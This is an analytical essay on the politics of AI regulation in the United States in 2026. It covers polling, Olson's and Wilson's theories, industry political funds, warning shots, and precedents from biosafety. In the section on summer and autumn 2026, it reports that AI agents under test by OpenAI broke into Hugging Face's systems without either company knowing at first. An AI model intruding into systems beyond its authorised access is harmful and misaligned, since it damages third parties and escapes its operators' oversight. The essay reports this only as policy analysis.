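Voters had many other worries that autumn. The United States had gone to war with Iran earlier in the year, and fuel prices had risen. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,062 adults, 74 percent were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, compared with 50 percent for the role of AI in the economy. In late October, inflation mattered more to Americans than at any time in the four years it had been their main concern, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war were the leading issues in Gallup's poll from 1 to 19 October. Half of voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same of healthcare, and 47 percent of the war, according to UA.News' *Gallup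 names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

Congressional staff thought that voters cared even less about AI. In a spring survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staff named the three issues they expected to matter most in the midterms. Inflation was named by 93 percent, and AI and data centres by 6 percent. Staff advise members on how to spend their time, so this belief would have held back AI bills even if it was wrong.

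It may well have been wrong. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure can't be compared directly with the 44 percent from a month earlier, because the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and a voter angry about an electricity bill could say yes without caring about superintelligence. But even 44 percent was a lot for an issue that had hardly featured in the 2024 campaign.

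Voters who do care about AI can't easily tell which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the subject. Only about half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better. The Annenberg researchers suggest this could be an opportunity for whichever party takes up the issue first. Until one does, legislators who vote against AI regulation have little reason to expect voters to punish them.

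### Who has a reason to fight

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $200 to each of 250 million American adults and would cost five AI companies $4 billion each. The public would gain $50 billion and the companies would lose $20 billion, so the country would be $30 billion better off.

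Suppose a $100 million campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That is worth a tenth of $4 billion, or $400 million, to one company. This is four times the campaign's cost, so the company would come out ahead even if the other four contributed nothing. A citizen who spends an evening lobbying for the rule might raise its chance of passing by one in a million, which is worth a fiftieth of a cent to them. The public could match the companies' $100 million if every adult gave 40 cents, but people would benefit from the rule whether or not they had paid, so most would leave it to others.

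Higher stakes change this less than one might expect. Someone who thinks the rule would remove a 10 percent chance of being killed by AI, and who values their own life at $10 million (close to the figure American regulators use), has $1 million at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome is still worth only $1 to that person. Lobbying makes sense mainly for people who also count everybody else's lives. Such people exist, and some are very determined, which is a weakness in Olson's theory, but there are far fewer of them than people who tell pollsters AI is moving too fast.

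The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who bears the burden of a policy as well as who gains from it. Wilson named the four kinds of politics in this table but did not provide the AI and pandemic examples.

| | Many people gain a little | A few gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay a little** | Majoritarian politics: pandemic stockpiles | Client politics: a subsidy for one industry |
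| **A few pay a lot** | Entrepreneurial politics: limits on advanced AI | Interest-group politics: a fight between two industries |

Limits on advanced AI fall in the category of Wilson's scheme that is hardest for reformers. Wilson called it entrepreneurial because such laws usually need someone to act on behalf of people who aren't organised, often with the help of a scandal. The lawyer Ralph Nader did this for car safety and defeated one of the most powerful industries in the country. He published a book on dangerous cars in 1965, General Motors was caught having him followed by private detectives, and both houses of Congress passed a safety law in 1966 without a single vote against it.

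No industry defended the coronavirus. Some companies profited from the pandemic, such as vaccine makers and the video-call company Zoom, whose shares fell sharply on good vaccine news in November 2020. But they made their money by helping people fight or avoid the virus, not by spreading it. Lockdowns hurt businesses such as airlines and restaurants, but these businesses also wanted the virus gone. Many of their customers would have stayed away during an outbreak anyway, and governments paid much of their wage bill.

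The AI industry has begun to spend on elections at the scale in the example. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Some of its advertisements attacked Bores's earlier work for the data company Palantir and didn't mention AI. A fund like this can work without winning an argument about AI, as long as other legislators notice what happened to Bores. Senator Chris Van Hollen blames "political corruption" for the lack of rules, and Common Dreams puts the industry's spending on lobbying and campaigns at tens of millions of dollars.

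The industry is also divided, which Olson's theory doesn't predict. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Trump asked when anyone had ever seen industry leaders call for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

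Companies can have good reasons to ask for rules. Each may want to slow down but fear that its rivals won't, and a law would bind them all. Large companies can also afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. It is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Later that month Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and four other technology executives signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as letting auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nvidia, which sells the chips AI developers use, also has money at stake. Jensen Huang, who runs the company, has played down the danger and opposed new rules.

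The people who want restrictions are divided too. They include parents worried about chatbots, unions worried about jobs, neighbours of data centres and people who fear extinction. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that some of them think talk of extinction is industry hype, while some who fear extinction think the complaints about water use are greatly exaggerated. Each group could stop campaigning once it got a rule that addressed its own concern.

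### No emergency powers

In 2020 ministers and governors closed schools and shops under existing laws. But no American law clearly lets an official halt the development of an AI system because it is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

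Officials can act quickly against a particular AI model when they want to. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and then lifted them, ending a standoff with the company (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, and a company can keep developing a model it isn't allowed to export. Joe Biden had issued an order under a Korean War-era law that made developers report their safety tests, but Trump cancelled it when he returned to office in January 2025.

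Without existing powers, restrictions have to go through Congress, which is slow. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published their original proposal as a single 269-page draft, which would have needed attention from up to eight House committees. They then split it into 11 bills, not counting the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September those 11 had cleared the science committee but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The House then had only days left before a recess lasting until after the election, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. In March 2020, by contrast, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks.

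### Rivalry with China

Opponents of restrictions often argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly on the grounds that differing state rules would make it harder to keep pace with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). There was no similar argument against controlling COVID-19, because a country that controlled the virus better than its neighbours was better off whatever they did.

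The public seems less persuaded by this than the president. Most people in the CBS poll said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But most people favored caution over speed in two polls that made them choose. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they preferred a careful approach, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead.

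Many people evidently want both safety and American leadership in AI, and would choose safety if they couldn't have both. Trump's voters, whom Republicans in Congress have the most reason to listen to, are less sure. Almost half of them told Politico that the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

The argument has some merit, because a ban in one country would not stop another from building a dangerous system. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would take an agreement with China, and compares such an agreement to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the argument works only if each side thinks winning the race would be good for it. In Grace's simple game of two rivals, neither side gains by racing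 alone if both think the technology is more likely than not to destroy them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The technology scholar David Collingridge described another obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. A government that had foreseen traffic deaths and smog could have planned its towns differently, but half a century later people depended on driving in their daily lives.

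AI may be well into the second stage. The president regards the industry as a driver of the stock market, and spending on data centres is propping up economic growth. Two-thirds of Americans used AI in a recent month. Yet the worst predicted harms are still uncertain, so governments don't know exactly what to prevent, and preventing it would already be expensive.

A virus creates a similar dilemma. An outbreak is easiest to stop when there are a few dozen cases and nobody knows how bad it will be. But the uncertainty about COVID-19 lasted weeks. Learning about the harm from a technology takes years, and people come to rely on the technology during that time.

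Governments have restricted technologies both early and late. They banned human cloning before anyone was using it, and they eventually got rid of leaded petrol, which nearly every driver used. The Collingridge dilemma can still become an excuse for doing nothing, since it seems to imply that every moment is either too early or too late. Collingridge himself advised keeping technologies flexible, so that mistakes are easier to correct. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from one Democrat and one Republican, would apply a version of this advice to AI. It would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their most advanced systems, which would be useful even if nobody knew in advance what would go wrong.

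### Where the voters won

Americans did restrict one part of the AI industry, data centre construction, in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures against data centres in 10 states, and voters sided with opponents of the centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported that month. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news outlet Capital B.

Data centres are a more tangible political issue than superintelligence because people can see and hear them, and many blame them for their electricity bills. The burden of a data centre falls on one town while the benefits go to AI users everywhere, so the neighbours have as much reason to fight as the company does. They also know one another and can meet in person, which solves much of Olson's collective action problem. In Wilson's terms, the issue moves from entrepreneurial politics, where restrictions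 have little hope of passing, to interest-group politics.

The rules also helped opponents of data centres. A data centre usually needs local permission before it is built, and the reactors and GM crops that opponents held back earlier needed permission too. Ballot measures let voters decide directly, even when legislators rank the subject low or fear an industry fund. Towns also gave up little by refusing. A town that rejects a data centre may lose tax revenue and some construction jobs, but its residents can still use chatbots that run in another state.

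Dislike of data centres crosses party lines, though it is stronger among Democrats. In the Pew Research Center survey, 61 percent of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8 percent liked them. Among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked such leaders and 14 percent liked them. In the spring, the Annenberg survey had found that 49 percent of respondents opposed new data centres in their area and 30 percent were neutral.

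These votes may do little about the dangers that frighten people most. If a company can build in the next county, the measures change where AI runs and perhaps what it costs. They would slow AI development only if so many places refused that companies ran short of sites. Local resistance has grown into a larger movement before. The German campaign against nuclear power began with people who lived near one planned reactor. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan in November after campaigning against data centres and for a pause in AI development. But Understanding AI doubts that most people who stop a data centre will stay involved once their own town is safe.

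### The bills in Congress

Sanders and Casar released their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, it defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced systems before anyone could deploy them, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

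*The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, reports that there were three other major proposals by 4 December. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none had become law.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
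- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

The original package from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. That matters because states have done more than Congress, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the midterms.

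Democrats will also control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They read the election as a mandate to act on AI. But incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

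Trump's tone on AI has changed more than his position. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and in early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

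Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans to pass one. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Those members answer mainly to Republican voters, only a third of whom called AI very important to their vote.

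## Do accidents and warnings from insiders bring restrictions?

Some people who want AI restricted expect a *warning shot* to bring the restrictions that public support in opinion polls has not. A warning shot is an accident or near miss that shows a danger without causing the full catastrophe. When Thomas Friedman made his prediction about pitchforks, he assumed that a bad enough accident would turn the public against the industry. Others point out that COVID-19 was far worse than a near miss, and it still didn't lead governments to prepare properly for the next pandemic.

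### The argument over warning shots

The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* attributes the pessimistic view to the writer David Chapman and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared Chapman's comment on Twitter. In the post's summary, they hold that governments would ignore an AI disaster because they went back to ignoring pandemics after the pandemic killed several million people and did enormous economic damage.

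A stronger version of this argument is that preventing pandemics should be politically easier than restricting AI, because no company makes money by spreading viruses. If governments did not act to prevent another pandemic after millions of deaths, they probably won't restrict AI after a smaller disaster, especially with a rich industry offering other explanations for what went wrong.

The post replies that a pandemic is the wrong precedent because people see it as a natural event, with nobody to punish. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Americans had an industry to blame, and regulators made new reactors too expensive to build even though the accident may have killed no one. According to the post, Google or Facebook would be just as easy to blame for an AI disaster, and the response would probably resemble the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with huge new security agencies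 and "a war in the wrong country".

Three Mile Island is a weaker example of an accident bringing restrictions than the post assumes, because American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979. Italy's vote after Chernobyl is a better example. A reader of the post also noted that preparing for pandemics takes public money every year, while a rule that holds back an industry costs the government little, and voters rarely notice the lost growth.

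Blame may be hard to assign, though. Another reader imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts say that an AI system hacked the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI was responsible, but nobody knows which one, and the explosion is no longer news. Something similar happened with COVID-19, which may have come from a laboratory.

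Several readers doubted that restrictions passed in anger would help, because Congress might accidentally ban useful safety research, or the most advanced projects might move abroad or continue in secret. One reader thought that a warning shot could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI as easily as delay it, and that it would save only a society already close to handling the problem well.

### Focusing events

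Political scientists have studied the same question as research on "focusing events". In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, hits a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He called these events "potential" because many change nothing.

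In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had by then been arguing about oil spill laws for more than a decade. In August 1990 it unanimously passed a law that made companies pay more for spills and required new tankers to have double hulls.

COVID-19 is a poor comparison for a sudden accident because it spread over months and harmed people everywhere, so no particular group of victims could demand that it never happen again. This difference supports the forum post's argument, since a sudden AI accident with obvious victims would be more like an oil spill than a pandemic. It gives the argument little support if the harm from AI comes gradually.

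Birkland also compared what witnesses told Congress after different kinds of disaster. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers came with proposals for safer buildings. No comparable group existed for hurricanes for most of the period, and those hearings concentrated on relief. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland found that governments mostly adopt ideas that people were already promoting before the event. Disasters draw attention to those ideas but rarely produce good policy by themselves.

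### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research that makes pathogens more dangerous or easier to spread is a good test of the dispute. The United States restricted it after some minor accidents, but then did little for years after a pandemic that such research might have caused.

The controversy began in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics thought the knowledge was not worth the risk of an escape. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year and then resumed them.

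In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed about 75 colleagues to live anthrax. The agency had also sent out a flu sample that it had accidentally contaminated with deadly bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory's storage room near Washington. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved gain-of-function research. But scientists who opposed that research already had a proposal, and in July they organised to campaign for it. In October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

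The pause affected 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, later let ten continue. It ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies chose to send it, and by 2021 it had reviewed three. In January 2023, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, criticized the department for not explaining how likely a dangerous result had to be before a project needed review.

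After 2020 almost everyone had heard of gain-of-function research, but new rules came slowly. In December 2022 Congress stopped the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China, and in 2023 Florida banned the riskiest research. The Biden administration published a broader federal policy in May 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began, and gave institutions another year to prepare.

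On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries including China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy. In July the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The White House was supposed to finish the new policy within 120 days, but had still not published it at the end of 2025.

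This history supports the claim from Chapman's side that a catastrophe can lead to little prevention, at least for several years. It also supports the forum post's claim that blame matters. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and the CIA had only "low confidence" in its January 2025 judgement that a laboratory was the more likely source. The strictest federal measure came when a president who blamed a laboratory returned to office, though the evidence had changed little by then.

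The size of the accident mattered less than either side assumed. In 2014 the mistakes were small, but everyone knew who had made them, critics were organised, and the government could act by withholding its own money. Of these three conditions, only the presence of organised critics clearly applies to AI, and a government can't pause a private company's research by cutting off a grant.

### Mirror life

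Scientists have also asked for a restriction before any accident. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They published their reasons in a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and might not recognise mirror versions. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them either. Mirror bacteria could therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with little to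 stop them. The scientists thought building one would take at least ten years.

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror cells had been trying to make them. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up the work after learning about the danger. Scientists then met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation is not binding, so a laboratory could ignore it.

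The warning seems to have succeeded because the people giving it could act on it themselves. If Adamala and a few other groups stop, the field more or less stops, whereas an AI company replaces a researcher who leaves. Mirror bacteria also had no customers or investors, and the restriction still lets scientists make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

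So far scientists have agreed to give up mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone wanted, as governments did with human cloning. They still disagree about whether to allow a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. That decision is harder because a mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.

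### AI in the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times, and OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot".

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September got the most attention of any event. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training AI models. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Coxon's post had over 170 million views within about a week, according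 to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and the actor Matt Damon was soon answering questions about human extinction.

Very little in Coxon's post was new. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 about resigning from OpenAI over safety, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent. Smith could not say why Coxon's post spread so much further than the earlier warnings.

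The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has spent years teaching the public to treat its engineers as oracles, so hardly any journalists asked how Coxon and Hubinger had arrived at their claims. His complaint about the coverage is fair, since skill at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting. But insiders know things that outsiders don't, such as how seriously a company takes its own safety rules. The suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising is also less plausible when the speaker has just quit the job.

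Within days of the resignation, Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown. He said he was more worried than before because of the Hugging Face break-in and because AI might soon improve itself without human help.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics |
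| 9 September | Coxon resigns |
| By 13 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 14 September | Trump calls the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos polls Americans about AI |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar release their bill |

Polls taken in August and late September can measure only the combined effect of everything that happened between them. Even daily polls would not isolate Coxon's effect, because the events depended on one another. Smith suggests that people may have taken the resignation seriously because of the break-in or the mathematics result. Amodei's essay might have come out without Coxon, but far fewer people would have read it. Meanwhile, candidates in the midterm campaign were already arguing about data centres.

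### How much did opinion change?

The monthly Reuters/Ipsos polls give the closest comparison. In August, 36 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society. In September, 39 percent did, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, while 11 percent said the effect was positive. The increase was small for such an eventful month. With about 1,300 people in each poll, a difference of up to four points could easily be due to chance.

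Pollsters have asked about extinction for longer, but less regularly. The table shows how many American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first two results are from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and a YouGov repeat that November. The third comes from a survey with the same wording in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

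| Date | Concerned | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |

Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction both came in May 2023, between the first two polls. Concern did not rise after these warnings, and by the end of 2024 it had fallen by ten points. (The April figure may already have been unusually high, since thousands of people had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.)

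YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5 percent chose robots or AI, and the figure rose by ten points in 2023 (YouGov, *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival*, 2023). Experts' warnings were in the headlines that year, but ChatGPT was also new, and the survey doesn't show which mattered more.

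The share of American liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it went from 45 to 44 percent. These results can't show how much of the liberal increase came after Coxon's post, because so much else happened in those three years. They suggest that a summer of alarming news had little lasting effect on conservatives, unless their concern had fallen beforehand, as the whole country's did in 2024.

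Other polls from that autumn show the same division. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Americans of both parties accepted the pandemic lockdowns before dividing over them, but they have divided over AI before Congress has restricted anything. Any new law will need Republican votes.

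An October poll found more concern about extinction from AI than a poll from before the break-in, but the six-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought in early June that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while just 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. In October, 33 percent of adults saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People can see a high risk of extinction without thinking it likely, and adults who aren't registered to vote may think differently from those who are.

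Opinion had also been turning against the industry well before July. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects polls published up to May. In one national series, support for building a data centre nearby fell from 51 percent in March 2025 to about 25 percent in April 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27 percent. People with these worries might agree that AI is bad for society without having thought about superintelligence.

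It is unclear whether the small September increase lasted into November. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,705 adults after the midterms asked what the new Congress should do in its first 100 days. TRT Haber's *Reuters anketi* reports that 90 percent wanted the cost of living to top the agenda, and that fewer people prioritized regulating AI. People may still have been as worried about AI as they were in September, but the poll does not suggest that the worry had become urgent.

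### What companies and governments did

Companies responded faster than governments, mostly with voluntary measures that they could reverse.

- OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October, because it did not meet the company's standards in safety tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. OpenAI released a later model in November.
- OpenAI also began to monitor every training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Outside testers had found that it was not monitoring such runs.
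- Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
- Several technology executives signed their voluntary accord with Trump.
- California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported, arguing that the company should have foreseen it.
- Members of Congress introduced or revised several bills, but passed none of them.

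Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company giving something up. But Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two or three days.

In Birkland's terms, the break-in was a weak focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but few people could say how it had hurt them. Coxon's resignation was not an accident. But the groups that wanted restrictions were ready. Maxime Fournes, who leads the campaign group PauseAI, told supporters to "drop everything" and push for a global treaty. These groups had the attention that advocates usually get after a disaster, but without victims to point to, they were easier for legislators to refuse.

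### How attention fades

Attention fades even after events that dominate politics for years. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as their top concern, according to Gallup figures in GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). In August 2026, less than 1 percent did. Some of that decline is reasonable, because the United States has not had another attack on the same scale.

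The restrictions lasted much longer than the fear. Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers within seven weeks of the attacks and put federal officers in charge of airport screening within ten. The screening agency still exists, and it made most passengers take off their shoes until July 2025. An agency's staff and suppliers have a strong interest in keeping it, while each traveller loses only a few minutes. By Olson's argument about small groups, some restrictions are hard to repeal for the same reason that restrictions on an industry are hard to pass.

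Advocates therefore need a law to pass while people are paying attention, but they don't need to keep the public frightened for decades. In 2001 Congress was in session, largely united, and willing to give the president most of what he asked for. In September 2026 the president was calling the danger a hoax, and the House went into recess for seven weeks.

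## Does explaining a risk change minds? Evidence from older disputes

Campaigners can't count on an accident, so they usually try to win support by explaining the danger. Scientists and governments have also tried to change public opinion about technology since at least the 1980s, but usually to make people worry less about nuclear power and genetic science. Surveys had shown that most Europeans and Americans knew little basic science, and scientists feared that a suspicious public would stop paying for research. In 1985 a Royal Society committee under the geneticist Walter Bodmer told British scientists they had a duty to explain their work.

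Critics later called the thinking behind these efforts the *deficit model*. This is the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, and will agree once informed. If the model is right, people who know more about science should view it more favorably, and teaching people about a technology should bring their opinions closer to experts'.

### How much knowledge matters

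Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested the first of these predictions in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, using 193 national surveys from 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Respondents took short quizzes, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves or whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes. They also gave their opinions of science in general or of particular technologies.

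People who knew more were slightly more favourable to science. After adjusting for age, sex and education, Allum and colleagues found that someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz was, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If 100 people lined up from the most hostile to science to the most favourable, someone with average knowledge would stand, on average, at about number 50, and someone who knew more than 84 of them would stand at about number 53.

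The effect was larger, at 0.14, for attitudes to science in general. But general scientific knowledge, such as knowing about lasers, barely predicted whether a person would accept GM food. Knowledge of biology predicted this better, with an effect of about 0.07. People with more general knowledge were slightly less inclined to trust science to solve environmental problems.

Knowledge of science is weakly linked to favorable attitudes to it. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in 143 of 144 countries. Surveys can't show whether knowledge improves attitudes, because people who already like science may learn more of it. Teaching people and measuring the effect is a better test. In 2019 the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues had American students learn the science of genetic modification over five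 weeks, and the students became more willing to eat GM food. But few people will take a five-week course on a technology that worries them.

So the deficit model is partly right, but it is wrong to treat ignorance as the main reason for disagreement. In *Science Literacy and Science Communication*, a summary of two American reports from 2016 and 2017, the National Academies also doubt that more information alone will change people's beliefs and actions.

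### Why information can divide people

Information can also push people in opposite directions. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and several psychologists tested this with nanotechnology, which involves making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. They chose it because hardly anyone had heard of it. In one of their studies, about 80 percent of participants knew little or nothing about nanotechnology beforehand, yet 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to a brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009).

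Earlier polls had suggested that people would like nanotechnology more as they learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). Among people who said they had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47 percent of those who had heard little or nothing. But the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which reading about nanotechnology can't have caused. More likely, people who worry less about risks in general also read more about new technology.

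In December 2006, researchers ran an experiment on about 1,850 Americans. Around 1,500 read only two sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. The other 350 also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and a paragraph on its risks, such as harm from breathing in nanoparticles. Everyone then chose one of four answers, from "the risks greatly outweigh the benefits" (1) to "the benefits greatly outweigh the risks" (4).

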